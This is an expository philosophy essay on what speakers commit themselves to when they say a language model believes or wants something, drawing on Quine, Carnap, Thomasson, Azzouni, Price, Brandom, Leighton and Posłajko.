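# What we commit ourselves to when we say a language model believes or wants something

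## What it means to be committed to the existence of a belief

When a chatbot correctly names the capital of France, people might ordinarily say, "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France." This sentence ascribes a belief to a language model, a computer program that produces text. For the sentence to be true, the model must presumably exist. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief must also exist inside the model, roughly as a battery exists inside a phone. They call whatever must exist for a statement or theory to be true its ontological commitment. The question here is how much ontological commitment comes with the word "believes".

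Believing, like hoping, doubting or wanting, is a propositional attitude, which is a state that someone has towards a proposition. A proposition is the content that a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard pattern for reporting such a state as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is a sentence. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and somebody else may fear or doubt it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have "when we regard something as true". Belief requires no special conviction or reflection, since most adults believe that they have heads and hardly ever think about it.

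People explain and predict what others do by citing their beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Kalis, Christensen and Langelaan, in *Making sense of folk psychological practices*, find it in many social communities and ask what purpose it has. Some philosophers instead regard folk psychology as a theory, like old folk theories about the heavens. Beliefs would then be among the things the theory posits, and they might turn out not to exist, as the celestial spheres did. It is less obvious that a practice posits anything.

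A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, which engineers set by training the network on text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, often over trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training then adapts the network for conversation, using sample responses and human rankings of its answers. When someone asks the trained model for the capital of France, each layer computes new lists of numbers, called activations, for the tokens, and the model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, with the highest going to "Paris". Inferring that the model believes nothing because it merely predicts tokens is an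 example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't tell us what happens between the question and the answer, which is where one would look for a belief if beliefs are inner states.

### Quine's criterion

The usual test for ontological commitment goes back to the American logician W. V. Quine's *On What There Is* (1948). In one of his examples, people say that Pegasus does not exist and mean that there is no such thing at all, so using a name cannot by itself commit a speaker to a bearer of that name. Quine's criterion relies on variables instead. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment*, it holds that a theory is committed to a thing exactly when the theory's bound variables "must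 be capable of referring" to that thing for what the theory affirms to be true.

A bound variable is the logician's version of "something". "There are electrons" becomes ∃x Electron(x), or "there is an x such that x is an electron". This is true only if there is an electron among the things x can stand for, so anyone who accepts the sentence is committed to electrons. False sentences carry commitments too, so anyone who accepts "There are unicorns" is committed to unicorns, although there are none. Someone who is sure that language models believe nothing can therefore agree with someone who thinks they do about what must exist for the sentence about Paris to be true, while disagreeing about whether it exists.

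Quine's criterion is descriptive, and he had a separate method for deciding which commitments to take on. One puts the rival theories into logical form, judges which is best overall, partly by its simplicity and fruitfulness, and accepts the existence of whatever that theory requires. The criterion and the method are easy to confuse in arguments about AI. Someone who shows that explaining a chatbot's answers in terms of beliefs requires inner states has applied the criterion. They still need a further argument that this explanation is better than a rival that mentions only weights and token probabilities.

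The criterion rarely applies to English sentences as they stand, so someone has to rewrite them first. Quine's followers call this rewriting regimentation, and it can remove commitments as well as reveal them. "There are holes in this cheese" looks like a commitment to holes, but a philosopher who wants to avoid that commitment can say "the cheese is perforated" instead. Donald Davidson used regimentation to reveal a commitment. "John walked slowly" implies "John walked", and to explain why, Davidson took both sentences to be about an event, a walk, which the first describes as slow. On his account, people who talk about walking already quantify over events.

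### Two formulas for one sentence

Write m for the model and p for the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. The simplest regimentation is

B(m, p)

where B stands for "believes". Quine's strict notation has no names, so the full version runs: there is an x and there is a y, x is the model, y is the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, and x believes y. The variables must range over a model and a proposition. No inner state of the model appears anywhere.

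We could even avoid commitment to propositions by treating "believes that Paris is the capital of France" as a single indivisible predicate, much like "perforated", so that only the believer has to exist. But we would then need a new primitive predicate for everything anyone can believe, and some simple inferences would be hard to explain. Suppose that the model believes everything the user said, and that the user said that Paris is the capital of France. It follows that the model believes it too. The inference is trivial if propositions can be values of a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* treats sentences of this kind, such as "Jack believes everything Jill believes", as belief ascriptions like any other.

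Philosophers have argued since Gottlob Frege about what distinguishes one proposition from another. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but does not, it seems, believe that Clark Kent is strong, though Superman is Clark Kent. If so, these must be different propositions, even though both attribute strength to the same man. Still, a proposition is an abstract thing that many believers can share, so a commitment to propositions does not commit us to any claim about what is inside a person's head or a network.

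Now take a slightly longer sentence: "The model answered 'Paris' because it believes that Paris is the capital of France." A realist about belief will want a second formula:

∃s (s is a state of m, s has the content p, and s caused the answer)

This also requires the state s to exist. It differs from the proposition p, since it belongs to this one model and has effects there. (For the shorter sentence, without "because", the last clause weakens to "s is apt to cause answers of this kind".) Part of the difficulty is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes, people sometimes use the noun "belief" for the proposition and sometimes for the state of having that proposition stored. "The model and I share a belief" may require only p.

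Realists can defend the second formula with an argument like Davidson's. We say that the same belief led the model to answer a quiz question correctly and to book a user's flight to the right city. We seem to be talking about a single thing with two effects, and the formula with s explains this.

A pragmatist, who judges what a sentence commits us to by how people use it, finds much less commitment in the same words. Kalis, in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, argues that when people explain behaviour with "because", they often use the word in a very "light" and pragmatic sense, with no metaphysical theory behind it. She cites Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that an ordinary person who talks about what honesty does is not claiming, even implicitly, that honesty is an entity. On this reading, the sentence's full logical form is B(m, p), and "because" marks a useful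 explanation. So far the two sides disagree about an English sentence, and they could do so while agreeing on every fact about the network.

Even if they settle on B(m, p), the realist has another argument. ∃x Parent(x) requires only parents as values of its variable, but nobody can be a parent without a child. Similarly, perhaps nothing can believe without having an inner state of the right kind. Examples like the parent one have led philosophers to propose an alternative to Quine's criterion. They say a theory is committed to whatever its truth entails, so ∃x Parent(x) is committed to children as well as parents. But this alternative gives up the neutrality that made Quine's test attractive, because to find out whether B(m, p) entails an inner state, we must already know what believing is, which is the point in dispute.

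What a belief ascription commits us to also depends on which kind of entailment we mean. Given that water is H₂O, water cannot exist unless hydrogen does, but no one could work that out from the word "water". Similarly, science might discover that believing consists in having a certain inner representation. Everyone who ever ascribed a belief would then have been relying on such representations without being in a position to know it, and inspecting the network could show that the sentence about Paris was false, however competently the speaker used the word. Some philosophers reply that a speaker is committed only to what an ideally rational speaker could recognise by reflection alone. By that standard, the sentence may carry no commitment to inner states even if every believer has them.

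Quine thought that sentences of ordinary language mostly have no determinate commitments for regimentation to uncover, and that a good paraphrase need only serve whatever purposes of the original are worth serving. If he is right, the only formula we can say an English sentence expresses is the one the speaker is prepared to put in its place. It seems sensible to ask researchers who write that a model believes something which formula they would put in place of that sentence, and their answers will probably vary. Other philosophers drop the test altogether. Jody Azzouni denies that "there is" carries commitment in ordinary language, and Rudolf Carnap, Huw Price, Amie Thomasson and Robert Brandom start from how we use words.

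### Thin and robust commitment

The two formulas suggest two grades of commitment. A thin commitment to beliefs requires only that ascriptions of belief can be true. A robust commitment also requires discrete inner states that carry the content and cause behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates views of the thin sort with the equator. To say that the Congo lies on the equator is to say something true about its position, even though no red stripe runs through it. Likewise, saying that someone believes something may truly describe how that person acts and responds, whether or not anything in the head corresponds to the belief.

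A thin commitment can turn out to be wrong. If the model answered "Lyon" whenever the question was in French, or dropped the answer "Paris" as soon as the user expressed doubt, a speaker with only a thin commitment would have good reason to withdraw the ascription.

Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that one can clearly ascribe a belief with no commitment at all. Researchers who study how people deal with robots have often assumed that one can. They often illustrate this with an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose participants described small moving geometrical shapes as if they had beliefs and desires, presumably without thinking that the shapes had minds. Datteri points out that attributing a belief can't just be uttering a sentence, because someone may silently attribute to a robot the belief that an object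 is a toy horse. He treats ontological commitments as beliefs about the robot, and sees no sharp line between them and the attributions themselves. He allows one exception, the instrumentalist, who accepts a premise in order to make predictions without believing it. But the instrumentalist isn't sincerely asserting that the robot believes anything, and the puzzle arises from sincere assertion.

What must be true for a system to believe a proposition p depends on what belief is, and three families of theory give different answers. Under representationalism, the system must have an inner representation with the content p that plays the right causal role. Under dispositionalism, it must be disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel in the ways typical of someone who believes p. Under interpretationism, the belief that p must be among the beliefs and desires that make the best rational sense of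 the system's behaviour. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), whose author prefers dispositionalism, describes representationalism as probably the dominant view in recent philosophy.

An imaginary alien, Rudolfo, illustrates the difference. He comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party, and behaves in every respect like a person who believes that a field goal is worth three points. If doctors examined him and found nothing that could count as an inner representation, a representationalist would have to withdraw the claim that Rudolfo believes anything about field goals, while a dispositionalist or an interpretationist could keep it. Many dispositionalists could still grant that representations produce the pattern of behaviour in actual human beings. They deny only that a belief ascription is about the representations.

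A thin reading does not automatically support attributing beliefs to the machine either. A chatbot has a narrower range of dispositions than Rudolfo, who has the full human range. Some dispositionalists count private feelings among the relevant dispositions, such as surprise on discovering that p is false. They could deny that the model believes anything about Paris without looking inside it, arguing that it would feel nothing if it learned that the capital had moved.

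Representationalism does not always involve a robust commitment. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs rest on sentences stored in an inner language of thought, and s could stand for such a sentence. Other representationalists compare the mind's representations to maps. Moving a mountain north on a map changes both its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis, and the map has no separate mark for each of these facts. Millière and Buckner point out that neural networks represent things by patterns of activity across many units, so a language model might store geographical information in a map-like form. Experiments will have to show whether it does. If it does, a representationalist who thinks representations are map-like could call the sentence about Paris true even though the network contains no discrete state for s to pick out.

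## Accounts that read commitment off the use of words

Suppose someone says that a chatbot "has some mistaken beliefs about French geography". Taken at face value, the remark quantifies over beliefs, so by Quine's criterion the speaker is committed to the existence of beliefs. Rudolf Carnap, Amie Thomasson, Jody Azzouni, Huw Price and Robert Brandom each give a different account of what the speaker is committed to. All five start with how words are used and would examine the chatbot's neural network only later, if they needed to at all.

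### Three views of "there is"

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, wanted to let scientists talk about numbers and properties without qualms. He argued that to talk about a new kind of thing, people adopt a linguistic framework, a set of expressions with rules for using them and for testing statements made with them. The framework for natural numbers includes numerals, the general term "number", words such as "odd" and "plus", and variables that range over numbers. Speakers who have adopted it can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, which Carnap calls an internal question, and can prove that there is. "Did King Arthur actually live?" is an internal question in the framework for ordinary things, and historians try to answer it by looking for evidence.

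External questions, such as whether there really are numbers, concern a whole framework at once. In the internal sense, "There are numbers" follows trivially from "Five is a number". Philosophers who argue about it must mean something else, but Carnap could think of no evidence that both sides would accept as relevant. He concluded that they were facing a practical question, whether to talk this way, and that the answer depends on how efficient and fruitful the language is. Facts can bear on that choice. For example, Carnap remarks that if a ball really escaped from a sealed box at a seance, it might seem advisable to give space a fourth coordinate.

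We already have a framework of this kind for talking about each other's beliefs. Whether Ahmed believes that the train leaves at three is an internal question, and we settle it by asking him or seeing when he sets off. The question whether a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France is harder to classify. If our rules for "believes" already cover machines, the question is internal and we can investigate it. If they don't, we have to decide whether to extend them, and saying yes would be more like adopting a unit of measurement than making a discovery.

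Much therefore depends on where one framework ends and another begins, and philosophers disagree about what a framework is. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton 2021) discusses Matti Eklund's interpretation, on which a framework is just a natural language. On this reading, anyone who asks in English whether chatbots have beliefs is asking an internal question. *Must Naturalism Lead to a Deflationary Meta-Ontology?* (Haug 2014) points out that Carnap's distinction would then show only that we can't ask questions without a language. That is true of every subject, so it doesn't discredit any of them.

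Carnap also used a framework's rules to work out what kind of thing the framework introduces. The rules for propositions let us say "There is a p such that p is not necessary" without adding a condition about anyone's state of mind, and he took this to show that propositions are not mental events. One could try the same method on beliefs. If speakers may correctly say that someone has a belief whatever is going on inside her, then beliefs are not inner states.

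Thomasson also treats existence questions as internal ones, and thinks they usually have easy answers. In *Existence questions*, Thomasson (2008) says that we answer them by analysing concepts and then investigating the world. On her view, a general noun has application conditions, the rules for when speakers may apply it, and things of a kind K exist exactly when the application conditions for "K" are met. In *Easy Ontology*, she argues from the uncontroversial claim that there are two cups on the table. It is a conceptual truth that if there are two cups on the table, then the number of cups on the table is two, so there is a number. In *The Easy Approach to Ontology*, Thomasson (2017) describes her position as a simple realism about the disputed things, combined with the view that the disputes are misguided.

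Similar steps lead from "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" to "The model has a belief", and so to "There are beliefs". On Thomasson's view, someone who accepts the ascription can't then deny that beliefs really exist. But this argument starts from the ascription in dispute, whereas we can see the cups on the table. We still have to work out the application conditions of "believes" and examine the model to find out whether it meets them.

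Azzouni blocks the step from "there is" to commitment. He suggested in 1998 that one could treat a discourse as committed only to things that fall under a special predicate, such as "is causally efficacious". Raley and Burnor (2011), in *The Predicate Approach to Ontological Commitment*, develop this suggestion. If E is the chosen predicate, then

∃x Belief(x)

carries no commitment to beliefs by itself, whereas

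∃x (Belief(x) ∧ E(x))

does. If E is causal efficacy, a mathematician can truly say that there is an even prime without any commitment to numbers, which presumably cause nothing. Quine's criterion turns out to be a special case. If E is a predicate that everything satisfies, such as "is causally efficacious or is not", the commitments are again whatever the variables range over.

If causal efficacy is the test, the remark about the chatbot's mistaken beliefs does not commit the speaker to beliefs. "One of its mistaken beliefs caused it to book a flight to the wrong city" does, in a way that is close to the robust kind of commitment. Many everyday explanations are harder to classify, because people say "because" more often than "caused". Raley and Burnor discuss a similar case in physics. Newton's laws do not explicitly mention causes, but with a wider theory in mind we interpret "F = ma"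 as implying that forces cause changes in velocity. Raley and Burnor call such commitments implicit. They also warn that adding "cause" to a theory that lacks the word may change its content, so that the commitments we find are those of the revised theory. A realist who reads every "because it believes" as a causal claim may likewise be changing what the speaker meant.

The history of science gives some support to separating quantifying from commitment. Around 1900 scientists had good reason to believe that there were atoms. Haug, drawing on Penelope Maddy and Zoltán Szabó, holds that they were also right to withhold ontological commitment until Jean Perrin detected atoms, which gave them a new type of evidence. Researchers who talk freely about a model's beliefs could take the same attitude while they wait for evidence from inside the network, though by Quine's criterion they would already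 be committed. Craig, writing about the metaphysician Peter van Inwagen, also finds good reasons to doubt that the ordinary "there is" commits anyone.

Thomasson rejects special predicates of this kind. Corfield's *Ontology Made Easy* quotes her book of the same title, where she denies that there is any "shared substantive criterion for existence", such as being causally relevant or mind-independent. Raley and Burnor could partly agree with her, since they allow different predicates for different subjects. The two sides would still disagree about the cups, because Thomasson concludes that a number exists and that the question is settled, while someone who follows Azzouni can grant that there is a number and deny that this commits anyone to numbers.

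### What the talk is for

Price asks why people talk about beliefs, whereas many philosophers ask how something like belief or moral goodness could fit into the world that science studies. As Haug explains, Price studies this talk much as an anthropologist would, and holds that people use different vocabularies for different jobs. Price calls this view functional pluralism and draws on Carnap to defend it in *Carnap, Quine and the Fate of Metaphysics*. The classic example is moral talk. According to expressivists, someone who says that cruelty is wrong expresses an attitude to cruelty and need not be describing any property of it. Price wants to extend this kind of account to language in general. "She believes that the shop is open" might help us to predict where she will go, to excuse her for a wasted trip, or to warn a listener against taking her word for it. Price thinks that once we have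 explained what such talk does for us, there is no further question about whether mental states really exist.

Price accepts that some things represent by tracking their surroundings, as the needle of a fuel gauge moves with the level of the fuel. He calls this e-representation, for "environmental". A sentence can also represent through its place in a network of inferences, which he calls i-representation. "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" has such a place, because it implies that the model has at least one belief about a city and conflicts with "The model has no beliefs about France". The sentence could have this place even if nothing in the model corresponded to it as the fuel level corresponds to the needle.

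Haug thinks Price's approach is especially hard to defend for minds, because animals perceived and felt things long before language existed, and would have done so if nobody had ever spoken. We can ask what those states were like and how they were related to the animals' nervous systems, and we can't answer these questions by explaining what mental vocabulary is for. Price might reply that they are questions for scientists, not metaphysicians. Haug answers that metaphysicians can draw on the sciences too, and needn't limit themselves to analysing scientific language. For language models, it matters little which discipline takes up the question. However we explain our talk of a model's beliefs, there are facts about what happens in the network when it answers, and we can ask whether any of them make that talk correct.

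In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom compares conversation to a game in which all the players keep score of each other's commitments and entitlements. If Ahmed asserts that the train leaves at three, he commits himself to what follows, for instance that it does not leave at five. He is also obliged to give a reason if someone challenges him. His listeners may repeat the claim and refer challengers back to him. For Brandom, a sentence's meaning consists in which claims commit or entitle a speaker to it, and which further claims it supports or excludes. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red makes no claim, because it does not understand what follows from something being red.

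On Brandom's account, when we say that Ahmed believes the train leaves at three, we add a commitment to his score without taking it on ourselves, and we may think it leaves at four. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as an account of meaning for language models. They favor it partly because it puts linguistic norms before mental content, which lets them stay neutral on whether models have mental content. But we could accept their account of what a model's sentences mean and still not know whether to add any commitments to the model's own score.

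Of these five philosophers, only Azzouni proposes a direct rival to Quine's test for ontological commitment. Carnap credits Quine with seeing that variables indicate which entities a speaker accepts, but disagrees with him about what accepting them amounts to. Thomasson's principle is about when things exist. It becomes a test of commitment if we add that someone who says there are Ks is committed to whatever the application conditions for "K" require. Price and Brandom explain ways of talking, and neither explanation includes such a test. Brandom's commitments are obligations that speakers undertake, rather like promises, and not ontological commitments.

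### The argument from practice

These accounts suggest an argument about language models:

1. How people use a way of talking fixes what it commits them to.
2. People use belief-talk about language models as they use belief-talk about people.
3. So belief-talk about language models carries the same ontological commitment as belief-talk about people.

The conclusion doesn't settle how much we commit ourselves to when we say a model believes something. If talk about human beliefs commits us to inner causes, then so does talk about a model's beliefs. A pragmatist who wants to conclude that we commit ourselves to little must show separately that talk about people's beliefs commits us to little. The conclusion also leaves open whether any model believes anything, since false sentences carry commitments too.

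An obvious objection to the idea that use fixes commitment is that established practices can be wrong. In early modern Europe, people cited witches to explain sickness and failed harvests, and courts had procedures for identifying them, but nobody had the powers that people attributed to witches.

The pragmatist can reply that use determines only what would have to exist, and that we then have to check whether it does. Carnap answered a related charge, from critics who compared belief in abstract entities to belief in centaurs or demons, by saying that a superstition or myth is a false, or at least dubious, internal statement. The claim that a neighbour's curse killed a cow belongs to the ordinary framework of things and events, and the evidence is against it. Thomasson could say that the application conditions for "witch" include magical powers, which nobody has.

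Both replies seem right, but they assume we can distinguish the rules for using a word from common opinions about the things it applies to. "Witch" may have meant a person with magical powers, or it may have meant anyone a court had convicted of witchcraft, with people wrongly supposing that everyone convicted had such powers. On the second reading, there were thousands of witches. We prefer the first because we think people would have withdrawn the word if they had learned that nobody had magical powers. The corresponding question about "believes" is whether speakers would withdraw it if they learned that nothing inside the believer carries the content.

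Speakers may also leave part of a word's meaning to experts. Most people who call a ring gold would defer to a chemist who had tested it. If they use "believes" the same way, use does fix their commitments, but this is little help to the pragmatist, because these speakers would defer to researchers who study the insides of brains and networks about what counts as believing.

### Whose practice?

People talk about chatbots in mental terms. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) give several examples: users ask a model whether it knows how to do something, explain an error by saying that the system confuses one thing with another, or ask how strong its belief is. Van Dijk and colleagues defend such talk because it is useful. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we credit her with a desire to catch the bus, and without knowing anything about her neurons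 we can predict that she may wave to the driver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. It can also help us deal with a chatbot whose inner workings we do not understand. It is less useful for landing a Mars rover, where engineers do better with a physical model.

Many critics reply that language models lack real understanding, and cite John Searle's Chinese room. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that people outside the room would notice no difference if a fluent speaker took his place. They conclude that "real" understanding is inaccessible from the outside in both people and machines, so nobody can use its absence as an objection. This seems too quick, because researchers can record what goes on in a network while the model answers, and van Dijk and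 colleagues see no objection to looking for patterns that correlate with mental content. Those patterns might give us a reason to accept or reject an ascription, even if they could not settle whether there is any experience behind it.

Because the argument appeals to usefulness, it is also doubtful that it has a single practice to start from. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that communities with different goals have different pragmatic values. A user may be content with any description that helps her get a good answer. A scientist may also want an explanation to be simple, have wide scope and cohere with accepted theories. Talk of a model's mental states may not cohere well with research that maps mental states to brain activity, since artificial neurons are at best a loose analogy for biological ones. An engineer who says the model "thinks it's still January" may mean only that someone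 should put the date in its instructions, while a philosopher who repeats the remark probably wants to know whether it is true.

If use fixes commitment, a user and an engineer may have different commitments even when they say the same sentence. The premise that belief-talk about models works like belief-talk about people might then hold for the user but fail for the engineer, who might edit a confused model's instructions but would probably not respond to a confused colleague that way. We would have to compare each group's talk about models with its talk about people.

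A belief ascription can also be useful without being true. Van Dijk and colleagues include imitations of dead relatives among the uses of chatbots that could have pragmatic value, since they might give consolation, though they do not advocate this use. A mourner may take comfort in thinking that the chatbot remembers her, but her comfort is no evidence that it does. Successful prediction is better evidence, because someone who is wrong about what a system believes will usually make some wrong predictions about it. Pragmatists who want belief ascriptions to be true as well as helpful therefore need to say which kinds of usefulness count in favour of an ascription.

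### Whether a model can undertake commitments

We do more than predict people when we talk about their beliefs. If Ahmed tells us that the train leaves at three and it leaves at two, we complain to him. He explains himself or apologises, and we are slower to trust him about trains. On Brandom's account, treating Ahmed as answerable in this way is central to crediting him with the belief. If models cannot be answerable for anything, we use "believes" differently when we talk about them.

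Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that language models take part in linguistic practice but cannot own commitments. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user points out that it is Canberra. The model apologises and uses the right name for the rest of the conversation. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity: the model adjusts to norms of correctness through patterns learned in training. A norm-responsible speaker must also recognise a claim as her own, see that she was mistaken, be able to offer reasons as her reasons, and bear the consequences of getting it wrong. In a fresh conversation the model might name Sydney again, which Leighton takes as a sign that it never really revised anything. On Leighton's view, the model's outputs are "commitment-apt", since they can work as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy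 and use the model.

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some can retrieve what they wrote in earlier sessions, but Leighton argues that access to a past statement is not enough to own it. To own it, the system would have to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, let it constrain its later claims, and take responsibility for any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something. A model may produce the conclusion that an action is right in one conversation and wrong in another, with no pressure to reconcile the two.

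Leighton's argument rests partly on how models behave and partly on how they work. The behavioural evidence could change, since engineers might build a system that, in every conversation, keeps a record of its claims, checks new ones against it, and retracts those it can't defend. That would probably not satisfy Leighton, who describes the gap as a difference in kind that better training will not close. Leighton also limits the analysis to current architectures, which fits awkwardly with that claim. The objection seems to be that such a system would still lack self-consciousness, which Leighton infers from the fact that models produce statistically probable continuations. That inference comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since token prediction may not be all that the network does. Requiring self-consciousness also brings back the kind of inner condition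 that a practice-based account was supposed to do without.

We also attribute beliefs to some people without holding them responsible for those beliefs. Leighton notes that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without the complex intentions that some theories of meaning require. We say that such a child believes there are more cookies in the cupboard, but we don't expect her to defend the claim. A follower of Brandom could reply that we treat children as apprentices and credit them in advance with commitments they will soon be able to keep. He could also say that "believes" has a looser sense, which applies to toddlers and perhaps to dogs. In that case, we should compare models and people using the looser sense, and the absence of norm-responsibility is no longer decisive.

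### Does a model speak, and does it believe?

Leighton's general approach suggests a more conciliatory version of the argument from practice. Theories of meaning differ on what genuine speech requires. Followers of Paul Grice require the speaker to intend that her audience recognise her intention, others require causal links to the things she talks about, and still others require states with the right biological function. Leighton begins with what these theories have in common, the idea that linguistic practice involves responding to what others say, repairing misunderstandings and correcting errors. A model does all of this when it describes the Louvre, learns that the user meant Paris, Texas, and starts again. We add a further requirement only if some explanatory or practical aim calls for it. Whether models "really" speak then depends on the framework. Leighton argues that we need no further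 requirements to explain how models help people coordinate.

On Leighton's account, people can treat something as speech about the world only if they are entitled to. This requires that others can challenge a claim, that speakers are prepared to revise it, and that observations can count against it. If someone says that the train arrives at three and it hasn't come by quarter past, she has to stop relying on the claim. People who read the future in tea leaves and explain away every failure would not meet these conditions. Similarly, we might be entitled to say that a model believes something only if we are prepared to withdraw the claim when the model's answers or actions count against it.

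But the approach does not extend easily from speaking to believing. Leighton takes it as widely agreed that language models have no mental states, and describes them as taking part in language without having beliefs. Those who attribute beliefs to models disagree. Pragmatists could propose a common core for belief too, such as being disposed to assert p, draw conclusions from it and act on it, and treat inner representations and feelings as optional. But representationalists would not accept that inner representations are optional.

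Suppose pragmatists are right that "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" is true in a thin sense. If we learned that a friend believed this, we would expect her to believe it tomorrow and to rely on it when she booked a trip to see the French parliament. If she told someone that the capital was Lyon, we would suspect a joke or a lie. A thin commitment alone doesn't support any of these conclusions about the model. Thomasson allows for something like this when she says her easy inferences will not answer many questions about the "natures" of the things whose existence they establish.

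Pragmatists can reply that we never drew such conclusions from ontology. We learned which ones are safe from long experience with people, and we can learn the same way with models. This is a good reply, but it means we have to test each inference on models separately. A user who has seen a chatbot answer "Paris" in many conversations and languages when asked for the capital of France has some reason to expect the same answer next time. If it then answers "Lyon", she cannot yet call the answer a lie. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, so she would also need evidence that the model still believed Paris was the capital when it answered "Lyon".

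## A smoker who quits, and whether belief-talk about people posits inner causes

According to the argument from practice, talking about a model's beliefs commits us to as much as talking about a person's beliefs does, so we need to know how much that is. Philosophers have long argued over an example Frances Egan gave in 1995: "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health." We can call the smoker Mary, as the editors of *Unreal Beliefs*, a 2025 special issue of *Studia Semiotyczne*, do. The issue contains ten critical papers on the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko's 2024 book of the same name, along with his reply. If Egan's sentence means that a state inside Mary had a certain content and made her quit, then anyone who asserts it is committed to the existence of that state, and a similar sentence about a machine presumably carries the same commitment. If it means less,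 someone who insists that a machine's beliefs must be inner causes needs a separate argument.

### Existing without being real

Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but are not real, using "real" in a technical sense that he takes from David Lewis. For Lewis, any collection of things, however arbitrary, has a corresponding property, so there is a property that belongs only to left shoes and Polish rivers. A few properties, such as those that physicists study, are natural, and others are natural to some degree. Posłajko counts a property as real if it is reasonably natural, and he has three tests for this. Things that share the property must be objectively similar, the property must play a part in causal explanations, and more fundamental properties must help to explain it.

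Posłajko treats the test of similarity as a test of whether beliefs form a natural kind. On Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's classic account, members of a natural kind share a hidden structure, as all water is H₂O. Psychological states don't fit this account well if they are defined by what they do. Richard Boyd's more liberal account requires a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together, as natural selection does for a species. Muhammad Ali Khalidi requires no mechanism, only that the category support robust and surprising generalisations. Posłajko thinks there is too little evidence that belief meets even Khalidi's requirement. Cognitive psychologists do not agree on how to detect beliefs, and they may be using the word "belief" for several mechanisms.

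Posłajko gives the example of two people who believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. One is a scholar of American presidents, and the other is a bored student who once read it somewhere. Both ascriptions are true, but the two people would say and do different things, and the processes in their heads probably differ too. Posłajko therefore sees no deep similarity behind the shared description.

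Amir Horowitz, one of the critics, replies that we often describe beliefs coarsely. If the scholar and the student hold the same belief, it should have the same effects in both whenever their circumstances and other attitudes match, so something functionally similar must lie behind it. If it would have different effects, they hold different beliefs, and the example proves nothing. The weakness of this reply is that it lets Horowitz explain away any dissimilarity by saying that the two people didn't share a belief. His point that functional similarity ought to count is stronger. If only a shared physical make-up counted, many of the properties that biologists study would not be real either.

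Posłajko's argument about causes, applied to Mary, runs roughly as follows. What her belief is about depends partly on her past, for instance how she acquired the concept of smoking. A double could have an inner state exactly like Mary's now, but a different past that gave her slightly different concepts, so that her belief had a different content. If a doctor gives both women the same leaflet, it changes their inner states in the same way, and both quit. The leaflet cannot change either woman's past. Posłajko concludes that the inner state, not the belief as a state with a particular content, made the difference to whether they quit.

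Posłajko in effect rejects the realist's formula from the first section, because he denies that any single state both has the content and causes the behaviour. Horowitz answers that we could just as well call the inner state the belief and say that we identify it partly by facts outside it. Similarly, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn still causes pain. Horowitz thinks no further fact could decide between the two descriptions, so we choose one by stipulation. If he is right, this argument can't show that beliefs are unreal in any sense that matters.

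On the third test, Posłajko points to the long and so far unsuccessful effort to explain content in terms of something more basic, such as information or biological function. He calls realism "a bold and interesting hypothesis" without adequate empirical support and thinks it safer to bet against it, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Posłajko nevertheless holds that beliefs exist, because people easily meet the conditions for having them. Some mixture of what Mary says, does and feels, together with processes in her brain, makes it true that she believes smoking is harming her. This resembles Thomasson's easy route to existence. Posłajko therefore disagrees with eliminativists such as Paul Churchland, who expect a mature science to do without beliefs, and with fictionalists, who treat talk of beliefs as a useful pretence. In the terms of the first section, he accepts the thin commitment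 and rejects the robust one.

### What speakers take a belief to be

Posłajko also thinks that ordinary speakers, by whom he means educated people in the contemporary West, conceive of beliefs as separate, stored inner states that cause behaviour because of their content. Since he thinks there are no such states, or at least no good evidence for them, he wants to revise the concept while keeping the word. His evidence that ordinary speakers conceive of beliefs this way is partly Egan's sentence, where "because" seems to work as it does in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded", and partly how experimental psychologists describe the way people read one another's minds.

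To explain how ordinary ascriptions can be true if the concept behind them is wrong, Posłajko borrows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people would report having and the one that guides their use of a word. Speakers might say that beliefs are inner causes and still apply the word "belief" whenever someone shows the right pattern of speech and action.

Kalis doubts that most people would say even that. As the first section mentioned, she thinks the everyday "because" commits speakers to little. She adds that philosophers themselves disagree about what causation is, so ordinary speakers are unlikely to all share one theory of it. Egan, too, denied that the sentence about smoking commits anyone to a particular cognitive architecture. Kalis thinks the psychologists took their picture of beliefs as inner causes from philosophers. Some academic theory does enter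 everyday speech. People now say that they are sad because their serotonin is low, which nobody would have understood a hundred years ago. But repeating the phrase doesn't mean accepting the theory behind it.

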